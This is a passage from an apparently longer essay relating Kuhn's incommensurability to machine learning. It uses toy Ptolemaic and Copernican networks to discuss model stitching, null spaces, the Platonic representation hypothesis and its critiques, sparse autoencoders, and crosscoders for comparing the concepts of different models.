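1. Train the map to reproduce the receiver's own vectors for the same inputs, without using the correct answers. A digit network is unlikely to produce its vector for 0 when it receives a plain red square, so the map would have no reason to pair red with 0.
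2. Train the map on some kinds of things and test it on others. A list of pairings gives no guidance about a kind that is not on the list.
3. Train a second map on deliberately wrong pairings. If it does as well as the first, the success of the first is not evidence of a translation.
4. Use one map for every task the receiver can perform, without retraining it for each.

Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that the first restriction, matching vectors directly, can be too strict because it also penalises differences that the receiver's later layers ignore. The second restriction seems the most important, because a translation manual has to work for sentences that its makers never considered.

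The two invented astronomical networks show how the second restriction would work. Suppose we train a linear map only on Mars and Jupiter, which both astronomies call planets. It has to send (4, 1) to (1, 4) and (5, 1) to (1, 5), and the only linear map without added constants that does so is the one that swaps the two numbers:

| Body | Ptolemaic vector | After the map | Copernican vector |
|---|---|---|---|
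| Mars | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Jupiter | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Sun | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Earth | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (2, 4) |

The map fails for the Sun and the Earth, the two bodies on which the networks disagree. If the Ptolemaic layer had four units instead of two, with linearly independent vectors for the four bodies, a map trained on all four could send each to its Copernican position. The disagreement would then disappear from the results, although training the map would have changed neither network. In a real experiment, we would train the map on many things besides two planets, such as animals, tools and weather, and test it on heavenly bodies.

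The fourth restriction is that Kuhn's manual must preserve the truth of every sentence, whereas stitching measures success at a task. Suppose we train a map so that the Copernican network gives Ptolemaic answers about which bodies are planets. The map has to send the Sun to the region where the Copernican network represents planets, and it will score perfectly on this task. But if later layers predict that everything in that region travels around the Sun, the joined network will also predict that the Sun travels around itself. A Ptolemaic astronomer gets the same absurdity from the sentence "planets travel around the sun". We can detect this error only by testing several of the Copernican network's outputs with the same map.

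Even with all four restrictions, stitching would still differ from translation. A classifier's outputs are labels, and whether a label is true depends on what it stands for. An accuracy of 99% also doesn't preserve truth in every case, and the remaining 1% could be the cases in which the kinds conflict.

### Partial translation

When a translation is a linear map, we can say exactly which distinctions it loses. The map's null space is the set of vectors it sends to zero. Two vectors have the same translation whenever their difference lies in the null space.

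Take the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), which sends (x, y) to (x − y, 0). We can apply it to the Ptolemaic network after adding Saturn at (5, 2):

| Body | Vector | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | (4, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Saturn | (5, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Sun | (4, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Earth | (0, 5) | (−5, 0) |

The map's null space consists of all multiples of (1, 1). The vectors for Saturn and Mars differ by (1, 1), so the map sends both planets to the same vector. It still separates the planets from the Earth, because it preserves the first number minus the second, which was this network's feature for being a planet.

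Losing a distinction matters only if the sender uses it. Let L be the weights that the sender's next layer applies to a vector. A difference v between two vectors affects the next layer only if Lv is not zero. We can call a translation complete if the map sends to zero only differences that L also sends to zero. It is partial if the map loses some of the differences that L preserves but keeps others, and it fails if the map sends everything to zero.

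Suppose the Ptolemaic network's next layer has a single unit, which computes x − y. The translation is then complete, because this unit also gives the same value for Mars and Saturn. If we add a unit that computes x, the translation becomes partial, because the new unit gives 4 for Mars and 5 for Saturn, and no map can recover both values from (3, 0).

*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) also uses null spaces, to explain why people fail to understand one another. In this model, each person has a space of values, a concept is a vector in that space, and a linear map turns one person's concepts into another's. A concept in the map's null space becomes zero, so it is invisible to the recipient. In one example, the dimensions are creativity, social utility and financial reward, and the map removes creativity. A plan to make non-commercial art goes from (1, 0.5,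 0) to (0, 0.5, 0), keeping only its social utility. A purely creative project, (1, 0, 0), becomes zero.

This definition concerns whether a concept's own vector becomes zero, whereas the one above concerns whether the difference between two vectors does, so they can give different results. Mars and Saturn both become (3, 0) in the table. Since neither becomes zero, both would survive by Amornbunchornvej's criterion, but the distinction between them is lost. A further condition in the same paper covers this case by requiring that the first person can approximately recover the original concept from the recipient's version. A map back from (3, 0) can return only one vector, and the best compromise between Mars and Saturn, (4.5, 1.5), misses each by about 0.7.

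*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) defines understanding more loosely. One person understands another if they can process the other's representation "without breakdown" in their own model of the world, even though the two representations differ. Takahashi calls what is lost in the process "transformation loss". Processing without breakdown is close to what stitching measures and has the same weakness, because a photograph classifier can process clusters of random vectors without breaking down. Takahashi's definition is also closer to Kuhn's notion of understanding than to his notion of translation.

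Null spaces are harder to use in real networks. Trained maps rarely send a direction exactly to zero. They may instead shrink it to a thousandth of its length, so researchers have to decide how much shrinking counts as a loss. Counting the lost dimensions is also not enough to measure the loss. Most of the text models that Jha and colleagues studied produce vectors of 768 numbers, and one model that also learned from images produces vectors of 512. Any linear map from 768 dimensions to 512 has a null space of at least 256 dimensions, but these matter only if the sender's vectors differ along them and the sender's later layers respond to the difference. Vec2vec is not linear, so it has no null space in this sense, though *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same purpose.

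A map can also mistranslate without losing any information. The map that swaps the two numbers of each vector sends only (0, 0) to zero, so it is complete by the definition above, but it puts the Sun where the Copernican network has the Earth. A null space can show that a distinction is missing, as when one language has no separate words for two things. But Ptolemaic astronomers could distinguish Mars from the Sun and still grouped them together. To find Kuhn's kind of incommensurability, researchers would have to look for maps that keep the Sun and Mars apart, work well for most other things, and still put the Sun among the wrong neighbours.

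## Whether different models converge on the same representation

If all good networks ended up with much the same representation, there would be little need to translate between them. Some researchers think this is happening, and their view suggests an argument against rival schemes:

1. As separately trained models improve, they arrange inputs in increasingly similar ways.
2. They do so because they all learn about the same world, which has one structure.
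3. Models that arrange inputs in similar ways have the same conceptual scheme.
4. So good models share one scheme, and any other scheme belongs to a model that has not learned enough.

On this argument, a Ptolemaic network would simply be a poor network.

### Two measures of agreement

Mutual nearest neighbours is a score for how often two models agree about which inputs are closest to a given input. For each input, researchers list the k nearest other inputs in each model, count how many appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all n inputs:

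mKNN(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the list for input i in model A. With k = 2, the two invented astronomical networks give these lists:

| Body | Nearest two, Ptolemaic network | Nearest two, Copernican network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | Jupiter, Sun | Jupiter, Earth | 1 of 2 |
| Jupiter | Mars, Sun | Mars, Earth | 1 of 2 |
| Sun | Mars, Jupiter | Earth, Mars | 1 of 2 |
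| Earth | Sun, Mars | Mars, Jupiter | 1 of 2 |

The score of 0.5 is the lowest possible here because any two pairs chosen from three bodies have at least one body in common. Random lists would score k/(n − 1) = 2/3 on average, so a score means little unless we know the score expected by chance.

The other common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks. Researchers subtract the average vector from each model's vectors, then multiply every pair of vectors entry by entry and add up the products. This gives a table K for one model and a table L for the other. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

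CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the models' representations differ only by a rotation or a change of scale, and about 0.01 for the two astronomical networks. Like the comparison of distance matrices, it uses every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. Mutual nearest neighbours compares only the lists of each input's nearest neighbours.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

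*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and networks learn to represent the reality that produces them. The paper compares this idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Kuhn rejected that view, so the paper brings evidence from neural networks to an older dispute about science.

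"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours two models had in common. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks agreed more with one another. To test whether models agree across types of input, the paper then ran 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through vision models and the pictures' captions through language models. For each pair of models, it scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

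The highest score was only about 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. This is still about sixteen times the chance level of 10/1,023 ≈ 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a single task, so training a network on more tasks narrows the range of possible representations. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best of them. Training also favours simple solutions, especially in larger networks, which narrows the range further.

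They also derive what the models might be converging on, for networks that learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't. In an idealised world, the product of two such vectors comes to equal, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two things:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The pointwise mutual information of two events, a and b, is positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures and descriptions have the same statistics, and networks trained on either learn the same geometry. This holds fairly well for colours. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear close together in photographs, and obtained roughly the same arrangement from language models' vectors for colour words.

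*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects, among other things, that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. The result about pointwise mutual information partly answers this objection, because it describes a definite geometry that a network could have. But the result holds only for one family of training methods in an idealised world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds no consensus on what the common endpoint is.

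### How much of the agreement survives

Raw similarity scores can rise without any real increase in agreement between models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives two reasons. Models with longer vectors get higher CKA scores even on unrelated data, unless the number of test inputs is very large. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs tends to be higher by chance.

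The researchers corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and then finding the best score over all pairs of layers again. They repeated this many times and took as their threshold τ a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. A raw score s becomes:

s′ = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14, so the large model now shows less agreement than the small one.

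Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' quality from 0.86 to 0.45, but left the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours near 0.85. The models did not agree on how far away the neighbours were. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which things are near each other.

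Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can itself remove a trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA changed from 0.68 to −0.85 after correction. When they compared a fixed layer, halfway through each model or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question.

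Their figures for single model families are weak evidence, since the test included only three sizes of LLaMA-1. But the figures do show how much the results, including the trend in nearest neighbours, depend on technical choices. For the middle layers of another family, BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and neighbour agreement was 0.84 when they trimmed extreme values from the vectors, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −0.92 when they didn't.

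You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the Aristotelian hypothesis is too narrow. They compared minimum spanning trees, which link all the inputs using the smallest total distance. After the same correction, models increasingly agreed on which links belonged to the tree, even though some of these links connect distant groups. Agreement fell when the links also had to have similar lengths. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees are weaker evidence that the hypothesis is too narrow than they seem.

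Two networks can also share a link but sort the objects it joins into different kinds. In the Ptolemaic network, the tree links Mars to Jupiter, Mars to the Sun, and the Sun to the Earth. In the Copernican network, it links Mars to Jupiter, Mars to the Earth, and the Earth to the Sun. Two of the three links are the same and have the same lengths. But the link between the Sun and the Earth connects the Earth to the planets in the Ptolemaic network, and the Sun to the planets in the Copernican network.

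### Coarse and fine agreement

The score depends as much on the number of test items as on the measure. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept k at 10 but searched for neighbours among far more pictures and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models with the same type of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

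Among a thousand items, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may just be the few other vehicles. Among millions, the vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's can be captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues set the length of the neighbour lists to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues got a similar result and attribute the score's fall in larger collections at least partly to the finer scale of the test. The two studies differ more in emphasis than on the facts, which are that vision and language models share broad categories but order the things within them largely differently.

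Longer captions did not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues compared how models ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at captions of 100 to 250 words, when it was only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. On CKA, a measure that gives more weight to the broadest differences, it was 83 to 92%.

The tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. When quality was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the original trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than their average agreement did. The trend partly continued when quality was measured by two tests closer to predicting ordinary text.

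The fine-grained disagreement between vision and language models does not yet make them incommensurable. The categories "cars seen from the left" and "cars of this make" overlap without either containing the other, so they violate Kuhn's original no-overlap principle. But the repaired principle allows both in one scheme, because what people expect of one doesn't conflict with what they expect of the other.

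Different models agree well above chance on roughly which items lie near one another, and this is the best-supported form of convergence. The agreement still grows with model quality after correcting for chance, but this trend is sensitive to how researchers prepare the vectors and which models they include. There is much less support for agreement on exact distances or fine distinctions.

### Whether the world explains the agreement

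Scientific models are a good test of the claim that the world causes the convergence, since physics is the same whatever notation a model receives. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some received the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others received molecules written as strings of characters. The representations in these two groups were more alike than those of vision and language models are. Among models that predict the energy of materials, those with smaller errors had representations more similar to the best model's.

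Two of their other findings count against explaining the similarity simply by the structure of matter. First, training data influenced the models' representations more than architecture did. One model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including one with almost the same design. Second, when models trained mostly on materials were given unfamiliar molecules, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. By measures of overall geometry, these representations were more alike than the models' representations of familiar materials. Models' representations can therefore be similar because they all leave out the same distinctions.

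Shared data is the most obvious rival explanation. Many language models learn from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared a controlled number of examples. In nearly all of their settings, pairs with more shared examples had more similar representations.

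Li and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the images the same. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In one condition, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In another, both learned to identify the full combination of shape, digit and colour. Similarity again rose with the overlap in tasks, as Huh and colleagues would expect, and it was highest when the models shared both data and tasks. However, the number of categories also rose with the overlap, from about ten to 800, so learning finer distinctions could explain part of the effect.

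Shared data may also explain some of the original result about vision models. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks that differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The weak models may have varied so much partly because they were trained on such different images.

Comparing vision models with language models avoids most of the direct overlap in data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) makes this point about its own comparisons, but also concedes that today's large models cannot be completely independent and that nobody has fully separated the effect of shared data from that of a shared world. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, usually with the same kinds in mind. Pictures of dogs in kennels and sentences about them both come from the human practice of keeping dogs. Agreement between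 a vision model and a language model could therefore reflect the structure of the world, the human conceptual scheme, or both.

The result about pointwise mutual information implies that a network's representation depends on which words human authors use together. Suppose that "Earth" and "Mars" each appear in 10% of the passages in a collection of astronomical texts, so that by chance both would appear in 1%. If Copernican authors often list the two together, both words might appear in 4% of passages, which gives log(0.04/0.01) ≈ 1.4. If Ptolemaic authors rarely do, the figure might be 0.5%, which gives log(0.005/0.01) ≈ −0.7. The two sets of authors see the same sky, but networks trained on their texts would converge on different geometries. Huh and colleagues' idealised world excludes this case because its descriptions have exactly the same statistics as the events they describe.

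Huh and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that researchers often want AI systems to reason as people do, and that this could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. An experiment in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) shows how strong that push can be. The distances that different vision models assigned to pairs from 1,854 images typically correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5. Adjusting each model's representation to fit people's judgments about which of several objects was the odd one out made the models much more similar to one another, although the images were the same.

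The tendency of better models to agree more fits both the Platonic hypothesis and the explanation from shared data. A defender of the hypothesis could object that if the human scheme were present in the data, weak models trained on the same data should have it too. But a better model captures more of the patterns in its data, including those that come from how the people who produced the data sort things.

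Agreement between models also doesn't settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how representations vary together cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs both when an animal sees a fly and when it sees a small black pellet, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents flies or flies-or-pellets. The question would remain even if two models shared this state and agreed perfectly. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would require studying how models use their representations in tasks.

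Kuhn attributed lexicons to communities, so he would have expected thinkers with the same training to agree. Well-trained Ptolemaic astronomers agreed about which bodies were planets, and students would have agreed with them more closely as they learned the subject better. Someone who surveyed only these astronomers could have concluded that the Ptolemaic kinds were the structure of the heavens.

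Even if the world has one structure, it may allow more than one set of kinds. The positions of the bodies in the solar system do not depend on whether astronomers group them by how they move across the night sky, as Ptolemy did, or by what they orbit, as Copernicus did. Which grouping is more useful depends on what people want to predict, and the Copernican one turned out to be better for physics. Huh and colleagues claim that fewer representations are suitable when a network has to do many tasks, so a network that had to predict everything might need the Copernican kinds. It could also keep the Ptolemaic ones for predicting what an observer on Earth will see.

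### Identical outputs from different networks

Networks that behave alike can still have little in common internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs.

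The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second in the usual way, from random starting weights, to reproduce the first one's picture. The two pictures look identical. Every unit in such a network also has an output for each point in the picture, so the researchers could draw what each unit computes. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the other network, the units' pictures were disorderly, and the two halves of the skull matched only in the final layer.

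The difference also affected what changing a single weight did to the picture. In the Picbreeder network, some changes opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while in the other network, changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

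They suspect that large models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3, an early large language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. A model with a single procedure for adding should not be affected by what it counts. This result is suggestive but doesn't show how GPT-3 was organised internally, and newer models rarely make such simple mistakes.

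The skull networks show that identical behaviour does not imply identical representation. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that large models converge, because drawing one picture is an easy task that many different networks can perform, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only where a model has to do many things well. The comparison may matter more for whether a network has a conceptual scheme at all. If a network handles the left and right halves of a skull by unrelated means, it has no general notion of symmetry that could limit what it learns next.

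### High averages and local differences

The step from similar arrangements to a shared scheme would fail even if models agreed far more than they do. Imagine two models with 10,000 concepts each. Fifty of the concepts have completely different neighbours in the two models, and the other 9,950 have exactly the same ones. The mutual nearest neighbour score is

(9,950 × 1 + 50 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.995

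The score has fallen by only half a percentage point, although fifty concepts would be more than enough for a revolution in astronomy. In practice, the fifty would also disappear from some other concepts' lists and enter others. With ten neighbours per concept, this would lower the score by roughly another percentage point, to about 0.985. Real models score much lower, even when they receive the same type of input, so a loss of one or two points would be hard to notice.

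A test on a sample could easily miss the difference. A random sample of 1,024 of the 10,000 concepts would contain about five of the fifty. Huh and colleagues drew their sample from Wikipedia as a whole, so few of its pictures probably show the bodies that Ptolemy and Copernicus classified differently.

Kuhn's late theory predicts a high average score, since it confines the difference between rival lexicons to a few connected terms. A high score is therefore compatible with incommensurability, and so is a score that rises as models improve. A low score is not evidence for incommensurability, because models might differ only in how they order items within a category, such as cars.

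The scores for individual concepts would be more informative than their average. If two models are incommensurable about planets, the low scores should cluster in a few related concepts, such as "planet", "Sun", "Earth" and "Moon". These scores should also be lower than the scores for the same concepts when comparing two training runs on the same texts.

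## Comparing the concepts of two models one by one

To score individual concepts, researchers first need a list of each model's concepts. They can then take a kind from each model and count which things belong to both kinds and which belong to only one:

| Relation between the kinds | In both | Only in A's kind | Only in B's kind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | none | some | some | A has "planet", B also has "comet" |
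| Finer | some | some | none | A has "planet", B also has "outer planet" |
| Cross-cutting | some | some | some | Ptolemaic and Copernican "planet" (5, 2 and 1) |

Two kinds can be incommensurable in Kuhn's sense only if they cross-cut, meaning that they share some members but each also has members the other lacks. Under the repaired no-overlap principle, the two models must also make conflicting predictions about the shared members.

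### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors from one layer of a larger model. It rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which usually has many more features than the layer has units:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The weights W and b turn the vector into a list of strengths, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most strengths at zero. Some versions encourage these zeros by penalizing the sum of the strengths, while the TopK version keeps only the k largest strengths.

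Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which uses two features with strengths that sum to 7. It also equals 5 times the third direction, which uses one feature with a strength of 5, so training favours this description. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts where it is strongest and often have a language model write the label.

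### Matching the dictionaries of two models

Dictionaries list their features in no particular order, so researchers have to match them across models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose strengths correlated best with its own. They then checked whether the paired features had similar arrangements. For middle layers of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the two sets of directions scored 0.70 on how well they line up after linear transformations, against 0.009 for random pairs. Distances between features matched much less closely, with a correlation of about 0.2.

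These scores cover only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the pairs, after dropping those that responded to punctuation, those with no keyword in common, and those where several features had the same partner. A difference in kinds would most likely appear in the pairs they dropped. Their method also required both models to split text into the same tokens.

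More recent work avoids the matching step by training one dictionary for several models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. They compared activations at points where all four models had just finished the same stretch of text, so the models could split the text into tokens differently. Each model had its own encoder and its own directions, but feature 500, say, was meant to stand for the same thing in all of them. On average, the shared dictionary accounted for 80.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries made for each model separately.

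Training partly forces this agreement, because it rewards the system for rebuilding one model's activations from another's strengths. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. The frozen dictionary fitted these models almost as well as their own dictionaries did. But the encoder and decoder are learned maps, and the stitching experiments showed that such maps can acquire the receiver's categories during training.

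*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) similarly uses a single dictionary for activations that small adapters have mapped into a common space. On matched inputs, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 (the number in common divided by the number active in either). The overlap was no lower for a model that had played no part in training the dictionary.

Features that respond to the same texts may still play different roles in their models. In experiments by Ognev and colleagues, scores for how clearly a label described a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for how a feature relates to the model's input and output correlated at only about 0.5. For Kuhn, a kind comes with expectations about its members, so two models could group the same things into a kind and still make different predictions about them.

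### Dictionaries that depend on the random start

A feature without a match in another model might stand for a concept that the other model lacks, but features also go unmatched when both dictionaries describe the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary.

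The amount of agreement depends on the method. Older autoencoders with a penalty on feature strengths agreed more than TopK ones, and smaller dictionaries agreed more than larger ones. Even among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

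An unmatched feature is weak evidence that another model lacks a concept. Suppose one model has 10,000 concepts and a second model lacks 100 of them. If the features for those 100 have no match, and 58% of the other 9,900 also go unmatched by chance, there will be 5,842 unmatched features. Only 100 of them, about 1.7%, would represent concepts that the second model lacks.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest that the instability is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. Using a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose's, they found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.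 Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed.

The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but apparently along different axes. For example, one dictionary might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of the features would count as shared, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

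Models that start from different random weights pose a related problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on one such model fails on another until researchers apply a rotation, which they can learn from a single batch of activations. In a small Pythia model, the rotated dictionary then explained 85 to 99% of the variation in the inner layers. This suggests that two training runs differ less than their dictionaries do, but it doesn't show which axes, if any, correspond to the model's own kinds.

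A dictionary is therefore partly a product of the tool. Two dictionaries of the same network could even contain features that cut across each other, as the Ptolemaic and Copernican categories of planet do. Researchers would have to show that such a difference recurs with new random starts, and doesn't also appear between dictionaries of one network, before attributing it to a difference between two networks.

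### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a single strength f for a given input but a separate direction in each model, dᴬ and dᴮ. A common version minimises this loss, which Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) write out in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*:

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding each model's activations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If only model A uses a feature, its direction in B should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with

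Δ = ½ [1 + (‖dᴬ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖)]

which is 1 for a feature that only A uses, 0 for one that only B uses, and 0.5 if the two directions are equally long.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a small Gemma model before and after its developers trained it to chat. They found two artefacts of the penalty that can make features shared by both versions look exclusive to one.

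In complete shrinkage, a feature matters less in one model, so training removes it from that model. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a feature with strength 1 should contribute a vector of length 0.2 to the base model. Keeping the full vector gives no error but a penalty of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dropping it gives an error of 0.2² = 0.04 and no penalty. Training therefore drops the vector, and Δ marks the feature as exclusive to the chat model.

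In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate feature for each model. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per unit of strength (leaving out λ). Two exclusive features, each with a direction of length 1 in its own model, have the same total penalty. The loss is therefore no lower with the shared feature, even though the concept is in both models.

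Minder and colleagues tested whether the 3,176 features that the ordinary crosscoder had marked as chat-only really were, by measuring how well each could help rebuild the base model's activations. Most failed. A version of the crosscoder called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch instead of penalising lengths, largely avoided both artefacts. The researchers added the contributions of the features it ranked as most specific to the chat model to the base model's activations. Near the start of a reply, the top half of these features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the bottom half. One of the chat-only features responded to false statements by the user.

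### Crosscoders for different architectures

A chat model and its base model share most of their training, so they are unlikely to have rival schemes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They reserved some features for each model in advance, so that a reserved feature had no direction in the other model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening either feature changed its own model's answers as expected and hardly affected the other model.

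To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the models' activations, used it to transfer the feature from one model to the other, and had another language model judge whether the two now behaved alike. Both political features got the highest score for exclusivity. This is a kind of translation failure, but only for a linear map, and they point out that it doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept. Llama can presumably describe the party's positions, so the feature seems to reflect a difference in what the models tend to assert more than in how they classify things.

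Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower political features in only two or three. On artificial data, crosscoders with reserved features found more of the concepts that truly belonged to one model, but usually gave more false alarms. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared crosscoders with and without reserved features on tool use. Effects meant for one model spilled over to the other by 6.1 percentage points with reserved features and 8.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

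Chaudhari and colleagues compared a model that sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks with one that uses all its weights on every token. They trained both from scratch on the same data. With their crosscoder, they found 18,940 shared features, 910 that belonged mainly to the model with subnetworks and 3,226 that belonged mainly to the other. In an earlier attempt, a standard crosscoder had classed many features as shared although their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular, and they concluded that it overstated sharing. This inference is weak because separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates, so the same feature can easily point in different directions.

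### What a crosscoder would make of the planets

None of these studies tested whether a crosscoder can recognise cross-cutting kinds. Suppose a Ptolemaic network has a direction that is active with strength 1 for each of its seven planets, and a Copernican network has one that is active for each of its six. A crosscoder could describe the eight bodies in two ways:

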